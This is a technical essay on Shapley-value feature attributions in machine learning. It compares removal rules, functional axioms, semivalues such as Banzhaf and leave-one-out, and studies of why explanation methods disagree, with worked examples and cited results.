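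A value that gives up linearity must give up other axioms too. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) derives SHAP scores without linearity, from local accuracy, missingness and restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. Young's theorem similarly derives the Shapley value from symmetry, efficiency and strong monotonicity alone. The egalitarian least core is symmetric and efficient but differs from the Shapley value, so it must violate strong monotonicity.

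Under the egalitarian least core, a feature's score could change even if its effect in every context stayed the same. In the three-party parliament, for example, party 2 adds 1 when it joins party 1 alone and 0 otherwise, and the least core gives it 0. Now suppose {1, 2} is worth 1 and every other coalition, including all three parties together, is worth 0. Party 2's marginal contributions are the same as before, but the egalitarian least core gives it 1/4. The Shapley value gives it 1/6 in both games.

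### Which choice each argument hits

One can sort these arguments by whether a different value or a different game would remove the problem.

| Problem | Does another value help? | Does another game help? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing has no clear purpose in explanation | Yes, if the analyst can justify the weights | No |
| An irrelevant feature scores more than a relevant one | No semivalue fixes the four-feature case | Yes, at a high computing cost |
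| Scores mislead about small changes to the input | No | For the average direction of change, but not for every question |
| The ranking gives a poor inclusion AUC | Often | Li and colleagues did not test this |
| Different games get the same scores | No | No |

Only the first and fourth rows are arguments against the Shapley value specifically. The second and third mostly concern the game, and apply equally to the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out. The last row applies to any method that reports one number per feature, even if it doesn't use game theory. The only remedies for that problem are to report more, such as interactions, or to test the model directly on the change that matters.

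## What removing a feature should mean

Several of these objections concern the game, which depends largely on the removal rule. The examples so far mostly set missing features to 0 to keep the arithmetic short. For a patient's age or an applicant's income, 0 is a strange replacement, and researchers disagree about what to use instead. Sarpong and Commey cite Sundararajan and Najmi's catalogue of four different "Shapley values" for explaining a model.

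### Six removal rules

Let S be the set of kept features, T the set of removed features, X a random row of the data, and b a fixed baseline.

| Removal rule | Output when only the features in S are known | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, b_T) | How does this input compare with one chosen reference input? |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_T)], with all of X_T from the same random row | What does the model return on average if we fix these inputs and fill in the rest from other cases? |
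| Product of marginals | E[f(x_S, X_T)], with each removed feature from its own random row | What does it return if the filled-in values are also unrelated to each other? |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | What prediction should we expect for a case that has these values? |
| Causal | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] | What prediction should we expect if someone gave a case these values? |
| Retraining | Output of a new model trained on the columns in S | What can the learning algorithm predict from these columns alone? |

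The do-notation, from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, means that someone sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. Seeing a wet street makes recent rain more likely, but hosing the street down does not. Causal removal therefore requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

Marginal removal and the product of marginals both ignore the known features when they fill in the missing ones. They differ only if two or more features are missing. If height and weight are both missing, marginal removal copies them from the same person, so tall people still tend to be heavy. The product of marginals can combine one person's height with another's weight.

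The word "interventional" causes confusion because many papers use it for marginal removal, which changes the numbers fed to the model, while others use it for causal removal, which intervenes on the people or things those numbers describe.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Two small examples show why the meaning of removal matters. Let x1 and x2 be standard normal features with covariance σ. If we know only that one has the value a, the expected value of the other is σ·a.

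Take the model f = x1 at the input (0, 1). The average output is 0. Under conditional removal, the worths are

v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = E[X1 given X2 = 1] = σ, v({1, 2}) = 0

The Shapley value averages the two marginal contributions of feature 2:

score of feature 2 = ½ · (σ − 0) + ½ · (0 − 0) = σ/2

Feature 1 gets a score of ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (0 − σ) = −σ/2. Gevaert and Saeys use the same example but print −σ/2 as the score of feature 2.

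Feature 2 gets credit although it does not appear in the model's formula. It is not a null player in this game, because learning x2 when nothing else is known changes the expected output from 0 to σ. The credit therefore does not violate the null-player axiom.

The other removal rules give the following results for the same model and input.

| Removal rule | Output with only x2 known | Shapley score of x2 |
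|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0, marginal, or product of marginals | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | σ | σ/2 |
| Causal, if feature 2 causes feature 1 | σ | σ/2 |
| Causal, if feature 1 causes feature 2 or a third variable causes both | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining with an ideal algorithm, if the outcome is x1 plus noise | σ | σ/2 |

Now take the model f = x1 + x2. Under conditional removal, knowing x1 also tells us to expect σ·x1 from the missing feature, so

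v({1}) = (1 + σ)·x1, v({2}) = (1 + σ)·x2, v({1, 2}) = x1 + x2

The dividend of the pair is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) = −σ(x1 + x2)

This is an interaction score for a model that only adds its inputs. The earlier example of two identical features, where the pair scored −2 at (1, 1), is the case σ = 1. Gevaert and Saeys give a constant interaction of σ for this model because they use −σ/2 instead of the missing feature's expected value in the worths of the single features.

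The scores of single features are affected too. Feature 1's score is x1 + σ(x1 − x2)/2, which depends on x2. At (1, 0) with σ = 0.5, the scores are 1.25 and −0.25, whereas marginal removal gives 1 and 0.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a similar effect of feature dependence on Shapley residuals, which measure how far a game is from one where every player adds a fixed amount. The residuals capture interactions in the model under marginal removal and dependence between features under conditional removal.

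### Axioms for the model instead of the game

Both examples satisfy every Shapley axiom for the game but can still surprise someone who is thinking about the model. Gevaert and Saeys therefore state four functional axioms, which refer to the model itself:

- **Functional null:** if the model's output never depends on a feature, that feature and every group containing it score 0.
- **Functional dummy:** if the model is a function of x_i plus a function of the other features, the score of i depends only on x_i, and every larger group containing i scores 0.
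- **Functional symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the model's output, they get the same score at any input where their values are equal.
- **Functional anonymity:** reordering the model's inputs only reorders the scores.

Gevaert and Saeys offer these as descriptions of what a method guarantees, and do not think that every useful method must satisfy all four.

A guarantee requires a value that satisfies the corresponding axiom for games and a removal rule that carries the property over from the model to the game. For the functional null axiom, the rule must preserve independence. This means that if f does not depend on feature i, removing i as well never makes a difference:

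P_{T ∪ {i}}(f) = P_T(f) for every set T

Feature i is then a null player at every input. Marginal removal, baseline removal and the product of marginals all preserve independence, because replacing the value of a feature that f does not use leaves the output unchanged. Conditional removal does not preserve it. For f = x1, removing feature 1 leaves σ·x2, but removing feature 2 as well leaves 0, so feature 2 affects the result even though f does not use it.

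The functional dummy axiom requires that removing i changes the output by the same amount no matter which other features are missing. Any linear removal rule that preserves independence has this property. If f is the sum of g(x_i) and a function h of the other features, removing i does not affect h, and removing other features does not affect g, so removing i always replaces g(x_i) with the same constant. Baseline and marginal removal therefore satisfy the functional dummy axiom for explanations of a model's output if the value satisfies the dummy axiom for games.

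Symmetry and anonymity depend more on the data or the baseline. For x1 + x2 with baselines of 0 and 1, the scores at (2, 2) are 2 and 1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a similar case from Sundararajan and Najmi. Two independent features each take the value 1 or 2, with probabilities p and q of being 2. At (2, 2) their scores for x1 + x2 are 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi regard the difference as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its mean moves the prediction further from the average. This reply is convincing because the scores are meant to explain a difference from the average.

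Conditional and marginal removal both satisfy functional symmetry and anonymity if the features are interchangeable in the data, as the two normal features are. (Gevaert and Saeys require only identical distributions for marginal removal, but with three or more features the correlations must also match.) The dispute over which rule to use is therefore about the null and dummy axioms.

### Setting an input or learning a fact

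Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal by arguing that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. For example, someone can change the blood pressure typed into a program without changing the patient's actual blood pressure, and the other inputs then keep their usual joint distribution. The marginal formula gives exactly the expected output after such a change, so computing it doesn't require a causal graph of the patient.

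Janzing and colleagues disagree with SHAP's original theory, which treats marginal removal only as an easier approximation of the conditional definition. They think marginal removal is itself the correct definition, and that approximating the conditional formula more closely would therefore make SHAP worse.

Covert and colleagues favor conditional removal, arguing that it is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The model x1·x2 with σ = 0.5 shows the kind of inconsistency that other rules allow. Suppose we know only that x1 = 2. Marginal removal gives 2·0 = 0. But among rows with x1 = 2, x2 averages 1, so the average prediction is 2. Conditional removal gives 2, which is also the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

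Other critics of marginal removal object to the inputs it creates. Frye and colleagues point out that breaking the dependence between features produces impossible data points. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland raise a similar objection, worrying that highly correlated features in risk management may get implausibly large scores.

The model 100·x1 − 99·x2 has two features that have mean 0 and are equal in every row. At (1, 1) the prediction is 1. Marginal removal gives scores of 100 and −99, while conditional removal gives 1/2 and 1/2. The large scores correctly describe the formula, but no real case shows a change of that size.

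No efficient method can satisfy both sides in such a case. On these data, the models x1 and x2 make the same prediction for every real input, so a method that uses only realistic inputs must give both models the same scores. The functional null axiom requires feature 2 to score 0 in the model x1 and feature 1 to score 0 in the model x2. Both features would then score 0 in both models, so the scores could not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

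### Redundant columns and unrealistic inputs

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both rules as general measures of importance and call the choice between them a catch-22.

Conditional removal requires the conditional distributions for all 2ᵈ sets of known features, and analysts have to estimate these with additional models. The scores also depend on which columns count as players. If features A and B are independent with mean 0, the model is A·B, and both inputs equal 1, each feature gets 1/2. Adding a column C that is an exact copy of B does not change the predictions, but A's score rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. This is because A's contribution is 1 whenever B or C comes before A, which happens in two thirds of the orderings instead of half. Kumar and colleagues give the example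 of a fairness audit in which B is a sensitive attribute and C is a perfect proxy for it, so that two audits of effectively the same model would give different scores.

With marginal removal, A and B still score 1/2 each in the model A·B after C is added, and C scores 0. But a learning algorithm could equally have produced A·C, and then the sensitive attribute B would score 0.

The other half of the objection concerns unrealistic inputs. Suppose an analyst adds a third column that is the product of the first two. Marginal removal of this column keeps x1 and x2 but fills in a value from another row, which almost never equals the product of x1 and x2. The model never saw such inputs in training, so its output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch, who found that permutation-based importance measures are highly sensitive to this extrapolation and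 can be very misleading.

A model's builder can also exploit this weakness on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations make the models look fair. Marginal scores are therefore weak evidence of fairness if the company that built the model has an interest in the result, and an auditor should also check the model's decisions on real cases.

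*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses teenage grandmothers as an example of an impossible case, but argues that users and regulators may still want to know how a deployed model treats a wide range of hypothetical inputs. This is a good reason to test those inputs directly, but a weaker one for letting them influence the explanation of an ordinary prediction.

### A decomposition that adapts to dependence

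A recent line of work avoids part of the dilemma by finding a functional decomposition with the desired properties and deriving the game from it. This is possible because every functional decomposition corresponds to a removal rule. The generalised functional ANOVA requires the component of each group to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of the group's features, so the component contains only what smaller groups cannot explain. Dividing each component equally among its features gives Shapley values.

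If two features have mean 0, the components x1 and x2 of the model x1 + x2 meet this requirement whatever their correlation, so the pair has no interaction. In the model x1, the second feature scores 0. This approach avoids both effects in the Gaussian examples, but it measures the model only on the actual distribution of the data.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula for features with finitely many categories. *GENERALIZED FUNCTIONAL ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends it to continuous features on a bounded range, if every combination of values can occur. On several datasets, components of one or two features often captured most of the variation in the output.

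The impossibility result for duplicate columns applies to this method too. If some combinations of feature values never occur, the decomposition for categorical features is no longer unique, and the analyst has to choose one. With highly correlated features, some combinations are so rare that the data provide little information about the model there. The approach is still promising for moderately correlated features, where the two older rules already disagree.

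### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither marginal nor conditional removal is right in general. They call marginal scores true to the model and conditional scores true to the data, and test each on a task that seems to suit it.

In the first test, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the platform LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their marginal Shapley scores and again by their conditional ones. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

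The test's design nearly guarantees this result, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the model's raw score changes when the feature moves to the average. The test shows that marginal scores predict what happens when someone edits the form. It doesn't measure what happens when an applicant earns more, since a higher income may also change their savings and debts.

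The second test used gene expression in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated columns and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by marginal scores, and both did better than chance. If the lasso keeps the wrong gene from a correlated group, the true gene scores zero under marginal removal but still gets some of the credit under conditional removal.

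But a simpler solution, using marginal scores with an elastic net, did about as well. An elastic net is a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated columns. Fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. For scientific discovery, changing the model may therefore be better than changing the removal rule.

Chen and colleagues also show that it can be useful to credit a feature the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years for 25,535 people in the NHANES survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body-mass index was not an input, but it got substantial conditional scores because it correlates with the inputs. The same method could reveal that a lending model depends indirectly on a protected attribute that its designers left out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that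 a plain correlation analysis can find such proxies too.

### Removal with a causal graph

Conditional removal treats causes and effects alike. If a disease causes a symptom, learning about the symptom changes the expected value of the disease, so the symptom can get credit for what the disease does. Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values in 2020 to prevent this. These values use causal removal, so setting a feature changes only the features it affects.

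They also split each score into a direct effect, from the feature's own role as a model input, and an indirect effect, from the changes it causes in other features. In the Gaussian example with f = x1, feature 2's score of σ/2 is entirely indirect and appears only if feature 2 causes feature 1. The analyst has to know the causal direction from another source, because both directions can produce the same normal distribution and the data therefore cannot distinguish them.

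Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, identify another problem, which arises when two causes share an effect. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. Carbohydrate intake has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise has standard deviation 10. Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 149 and a carbohydrate intake of 100. The reading alone implies a 91% chance of diabetes. Adding the carbohydrate intake lowers this to 47%, because the large breakfast explains part of the reading. Carbohydrate intake alone doesn't change the probability of diabetes, so its conditional Shapley score is ½ · 0 + ½ · (0.47 − 0.91) = −0.22. The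 score for glucose is 0.54.

Martin and Haufe measure how much observing one feature changes the expected outcome after someone has intervened to set the others. If the outcome is diabetes and the features are breakfast carbohydrates and glucose level, carbohydrates score 0, because a glucose level set from outside reveals nothing about breakfast or diabetes. This avoids a score from which a reader could otherwise conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

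The contributions behind the new scores do not come from a single game, because the worth of {glucose, carbohydrates} now depends on which feature we observe and which we set. It is 0.47 in one case and 0.15 in the other. Glucose still gets 0.54 and carbohydrates get 0, although the prediction exceeds the average by only 0.32.

The score of −0.22 also describes the model correctly. A good diabetes model should lower its estimate after a large breakfast, and a doctor checking the model would want to see that it does. The score is misleading only as a claim about what causes diabetes.

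In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features. In their example, feature 1 affects the output both directly and through feature 2. Marginal removal misses the path through feature 2, while conditional removal can credit feature 2 for the effect of its cause, feature 1. Asymmetric Shapley values always add feature 1 first, so its direct effect gets no credit for interacting with feature 2. When each arrow is a separate player, the direct arrow can be added after feature 2.

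Sun and colleagues prove that only their method meets four requirements, which they call causality, efficiency, externality and exogeneity. As with the Shapley axioms, their proof is only as persuasive as the requirements. It also assumes the causal graph is correct, and few analysts can draw a reliable one for dozens of features.

### Which purpose favours which rule

Most of the disagreement goes away once the purpose is specific enough.

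| Purpose | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which inputs a program responds to | Marginal | Depends on outputs for unrealistic inputs, which a designer can manipulate |
| Comparing a case with a meaningful reference, such as an approved application | Baseline | Another reference gives other scores |
| Finding indirect reliance on a feature that the model was not given | Conditional | Requires a good estimate of how the features depend on each other |
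| Finding columns that carry information about an outcome | Conditional or retraining | Redundant columns share the credit |
| Deciding which measurements to collect for a future model | Retraining | Describes the learning algorithm, not one trained model |
| Advising someone on what to change in their life | Causal | Requires a causal graph |

The product of marginals has no obvious purpose of its own, though its simpler mathematics can help with computation. It produces even less realistic inputs than marginal removal does.

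For an audit, it makes sense to report both marginal and conditional scores. A sensitive attribute with a marginal score of 0 and a large conditional score has no direct effect on the program's output but is closely related to features that do affect it. The auditor, who could not tell this from either score alone, can then look for those features and ask whether the lender has a good reason to use them.

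## When methods must agree and why they diverge

Two analysts can explain the same prediction and report different scores without either making a mistake. They may have built different games by choosing different removal rules or model behaviours, or applied different values to the same game. Dividends show how large the difference is in each case.

### The weight of a shared dividend

Take a single game first. By the result of Dubey, Neyman and Weber, every semivalue of feature i comes from drawing a number t between 0 and 1, letting each other feature join with probability t, and averaging what feature i then adds. Suppose i belongs to a group R of s features. The dividend d(R) is part of what i adds only if the other s − 1 members have joined, which has probability t^(s−1). The weight of the dividend in i's score is therefore

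w(s) = the average of t^(s−1)

The weight is t^(s−1), where t is 1 for leave-one-out, 0 for the alone score and 1/2 for the Banzhaf value. For the Shapley value, t is uniform between 0 and 1, so the weight is the average of t^(s−1), which is 1/s. When s = 1, the weight is 1 for all four methods because no other player has to join.

| Score | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 10 | Any s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
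| Alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 if s = 1, otherwise 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/512 | 1/2^(s−1) |
| Shapley | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 1/s |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let D_s(i) be the sum of the dividends of all groups of s features that include i. Two semivalues with weights w and w′ give feature i scores that differ by

Σ (w(s) − w′(s)) · D_s(i), with the sum over all s from 2 to n

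Groups of one drop out because every semivalue gives them a weight of 1. The two scores agree exactly when this sum is 0.

If the game is additive, meaning that no group of two or more features has a nonzero dividend, all four scores and every other semivalue are equal. If no group of more than two features has a nonzero dividend, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal, because both give each member half of a pair's dividend. Both values are then midway between the alone score and the leave-one-out score, as they were for max(x1, x2).

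Scores can also agree by accident. Subtracting a feature's Banzhaf value from its Shapley value leaves 1/12 of each three-feature dividend it shares and 1/8 of each four-feature one. If it shares a three-feature dividend of 3 and a four-feature dividend of −2, these contribute 1/4 and −1/4 to the difference and cancel.

### Why the top feature changes

The running example, f(x) = x1·x2·x3 + x4 at (2, 2, 3, 3.5) with a baseline of 0, has a dividend of 12 for the first three features together and 3.5 for the fourth.

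| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Banzhaf | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Shapley | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 39.5 |

Feature 4 ranks first under the Banzhaf value and last under the Shapley value. Its score is 3.5 under both, because it shares no dividend with any other feature. The ranking changes because each feature in the product gets a share of 12/4 = 3 under the Banzhaf value and 12/3 = 4 under the Shapley value.

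This reversal requires a fairly narrow range of values with three partners, but the range is wide with ten. If a product of ten features is worth 100 and an eleventh feature adds 1 on its own, each partner has a Shapley value of 10 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.2. The eleventh feature gets 1 under both methods, so it ranks last by Shapley value and first by Banzhaf value.

Reversals also occur in games without such a simple product. *Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2023) treats the 18 facts in a small database as players. A coalition is worth 1 if its facts are enough to make the answer to a query yes. Fact A needs one of three facts from a second list and one of three from a third list. Fact B needs one of two facts from the second list and one of eight from the third.

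B has 16 pairs of partners and A has 9, so B is decisive more often in small coalitions. A is decisive more often in larger ones, because B is never decisive when both of its partners from the second list are missing.

| | Fact A | Fact B |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions of 3 in which the fact is decisive | 117 | 176 |
| Coalitions of 9 in which the fact is decisive | 12,695 | 11,638 |
| Coalitions of any size in which the fact is decisive | 62,867 | 60,435 |
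| Shapley value | 0.2723 | 0.2766 |

The Banzhaf value ranks A first because middle-sized coalitions dominate it. The Shapley value ranks B first because small coalitions count for more.

### When removal rules give the same game

Analysts who use different removal rules can still end up with the same game. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give three conditions:

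- If the features are independent, conditional and marginal removal coincide, because knowing some features says nothing about the others.
- If the model is linear, marginal removal coincides with baseline removal at the features' averages.
- If the features are independent and the model is multilinear, all three rules coincide, again with the averages as the baseline. Multilinear means that the model is a sum of products in which no feature appears as a power.

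The last condition holds because the average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages. The running example is multilinear, so if its four features are independent and average 0, marginal and conditional removal give exactly the scores in the table above, which uses a baseline of 0.

Baseline and marginal removal can disagree even when the model is a single squared term. Let f = x1², where x1 has mean 0 and variance 1. At x1 = 0.5, the prediction is 0.25. Replacing x1 with a baseline of 0 changes the output to 0, so x1 gets a score of 0.25. Marginal removal replaces the prediction with the average output, which is 1, so the score is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75.

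Conditional and marginal removal agree for every model only if the features are mutually independent. Sarpong and Commey state this condition for agreement in general, but the two rules can agree for one model even when its features are dependent. For example, let x1 be symmetric around 0, let x2 equal x1², and let the model be f = x1. Learning x2 reveals the size of x1 but not its sign, so the expected output stays at 0, as it does under marginal removal.

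As shown earlier, conditional removal can give correlated features a joint dividend even if the model only adds them up. The values then disagree. The table shows this for x1 + x2 at (1, 0), where the features are standard normal with correlation 0.5 and the pair's dividend is −0.5.

| Removal rule | Feature | Alone | Shapley and Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
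| Marginal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Conditional | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Under marginal or baseline removal, but not conditional removal, a gap between the alone and leave-one-out scores is therefore evidence of an interaction in the model.

### Four questions that place a method

Fumagalli and colleagues combine these results into a framework. They locate a method by four questions:

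1. Does it explain one prediction or the model's overall behaviour?
2. Does it score single features, groups as a whole, or interactions?
3. Does removal ignore the distribution of the data (baseline), use part of it (marginal) or use all of it (conditional)?
4. Do interactions count not at all, partly or fully?

For single features, the answers to the last question are the alone score, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score, which they call the pure, partial and full effects. The Banzhaf value, which is not one of their three options, fits as another partial effect that gives large groups less weight than the Shapley value does.

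The framework also covers methods that were not originally developed for feature attribution. A partial dependence plot shows a feature's pure effect under marginal removal. Its conditional counterpart, the M-plot, averages only over cases where the feature is close to the given value. Sobol' indices, which statisticians use to divide up the variance of an output, have a pure and a full version.

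When the scores explain the variance of a model's output and the features are independent, their order is predictable. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that each dividend is then the variance of one component of the model, so it cannot be negative. As a result, a feature's alone score is at most its Banzhaf value, which is at most its Shapley value, which is at most its leave-one-out score. Scores for single predictions need not follow this order, because their dividends can be negative.

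One of their experiments shows how much the fourth question can matter. A language model trained to rate film reviews gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.54 with all the words removed. On its own, "but" lowers the rating. Its Shapley value and leave-one-out score are both positive, because together with "bad" the word signals that praise is coming. Whether "but" appears to count for or against the film therefore depends on which score is reported.

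Another experiment, on the removal rule, used a true function of three features and added a fourth that was pure noise. When all four had a correlation of 0.9, conditional removal gave all of them, including the noise feature, about equally high alone scores. Their leave-one-out scores were small because the remaining three features supplied nearly the same information. From these two most extreme scores, a reader could therefore conclude either that every feature matters or that hardly any does.

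However, the scores at the extremes, alone and leave-one-out, each require computing only two worths, while an exact Shapley value requires all 2ⁿ.

### GRANITE and its two sources of disagreement

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework to explain why methods disagree. It compares only explanations of the same behaviour and the same type, since there is no reason to expect a score for one prediction to match a score for a whole dataset. These explanations can still differ in their removal rule and in how they treat interactions.

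Their theorem shows that two scores with the same removal rule differ by a weighted sum of the dividends of groups with two or more members. This is the difference formula from the start of the section, applied to the alone score, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score.

If only the removal rule differs, let r be the factor by which knowing the features in S changes the probability of particular values for the missing ones. For a single prediction, the conditional output minus the marginal output is then

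δ(S) = E[(r − 1) · f(x_S, X_T)]

where the average runs over the marginal draws of the missing features X_T. Because the scores are linear in the worths, the difference between the two explanations is itself an explanation, namely that of the table δ. With independent features r is always 1, so δ is 0 everywhere.

Their example contains both sources of disagreement:

f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4

Here x1 is standard normal, and x2 and x3 are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given x3, x4 is normal with mean x3 and variance 1. Both x1 and x2 are independent of everything else. At the point (1, 1, 1, 1) the model returns 6, and its average output is 0.

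| Feature | Alone, marginal | Shapley, marginal | Leave-one-out, marginal | Alone, conditional | Shapley, conditional | Leave-one-out, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.76 | 1.38 | 0 |

Features 1 and 2 disagree only across values, because of their product. Features 3 and 4 disagree across removal rules, because of their dependence. Conditional removal even reverses the order of their Shapley values. (Herbinger and colleagues list the same formula for feature 4's alone and leave-one-out scores under conditional removal. The leave-one-out score is in fact 2·(x4 − x3), which is 0 here because a value of 1 is just what feature 3 leads one to expect.)

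GRANITE divides the data into regions and explains each prediction relative to its own region, to remove such conflicts. Among cases with x2 = 1, the product is 3·x1, so there is no interaction. Among cases with x3 = 1, feature 3 is constant, so it carries no information about feature 4.

The algorithm finds the regions with a small decision tree:

1. For each feature, compute the two explanations on the whole dataset and measure how far apart they are, averaged over the cases.
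2. Try up to 40 possible splits per feature, and recompute both explanations inside each half.
3. Keep the split that reduces the total disagreement most, and repeat within each half until the tree reaches its maximum depth or a region would have fewer than 20 cases.
4. Undo splits that reduce the disagreement too little to justify another region.

To handle interactions, it usually compares the alone score with the leave-one-out score, because these take the least computation. Another theorem in *GRANITE* limits the risk that positive and negative interactions cancel, making the two scores agree although interactions remain. If the features are independent, the average squared gap between the two scores, summed over features, equals a sum of variances of the interaction components. So if the gap is 0 over a whole region, the region has no interactions, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values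 agree there too.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals from Washington's Capital Bikeshare in 2011 and 2012, using ten time and weather features. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on test data for a boosted tree model. The first comparison uses individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot the prediction for one case as one feature varies.

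| Comparison | Source of disagreement | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | Interactions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance and alone scores for loss | Interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| M-plots and partial dependence | Dependence | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | Dependence | 26% | 6% | 3% |

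A neural network and a random forest gave similar results, with 2–16% of the disagreement left after three levels of splits. The regions also make sense. One important split separates working days, when rentals peak in the rush hours, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. The working-day feature affects this model only through interactions, so its alone score captures none of its effect.

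These reductions are large, but regional explanations agree partly because they make a narrower comparison, between an input and the others in its region. In the example above, the region with x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 has an average output of 3. At (1, 1, 1, 1), every method now gives feature 1 a score of 3 and the other features 0. Feature 3 still affects the model, but it scores 0 because every point in the region has x3 = 1. An applicant who wants to know why their output differs from the average customer's would need the regional averages as well as the regional scores.

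Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that effects that change smoothly may require many regions, which makes the result hard to read. For example, no single split turns a product of two continuous features into a sum.

### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The interviewees considered methods to disagree when they gave different top features, a different order or different signs. Hardly any minded differences in the numbers alone.

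They then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients. The results varied greatly with the type of data:

- **Text:** for a news classifier, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for less than 10% of the top 11 words.
- **Images in segments:** LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top segments.
- **Images in pixels:** two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

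Overlap in the top five features is a weak measure of agreement on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending. The dataset has only seven features, so two random choices of five would share 71% of their features on average. This limits what we can conclude from the methods seeming to agree better on which features were in the top five than on their order.

Four of the six methods do not remove features, so these figures provide little evidence about the choice between the Shapley value and its alternatives. The close match between LIME and Kernel SHAP on image segments is more relevant. Both fit a linear model to the outputs for inputs with some segments removed, and if the segments don't interact, the fit gives the same scores under any reasonable weights.

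Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. The study, from 2022, was small, but it suggests that participants often chose the more popular method when an analyst could have traced the disagreement to a modelling choice.

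*XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME on weather and credit data and reports that the three do not always give a range of feature values the same direction or size of effect. It lists interactions between features among the possible reasons. Interactions can explain why LIME disagrees with the other two, but they cannot by themselves explain a disagreement between TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP, since both estimate Shapley values and treat interactions in the same way. A disagreement between those two has to come from the removal rule, the output being explained or errors in the estimate.

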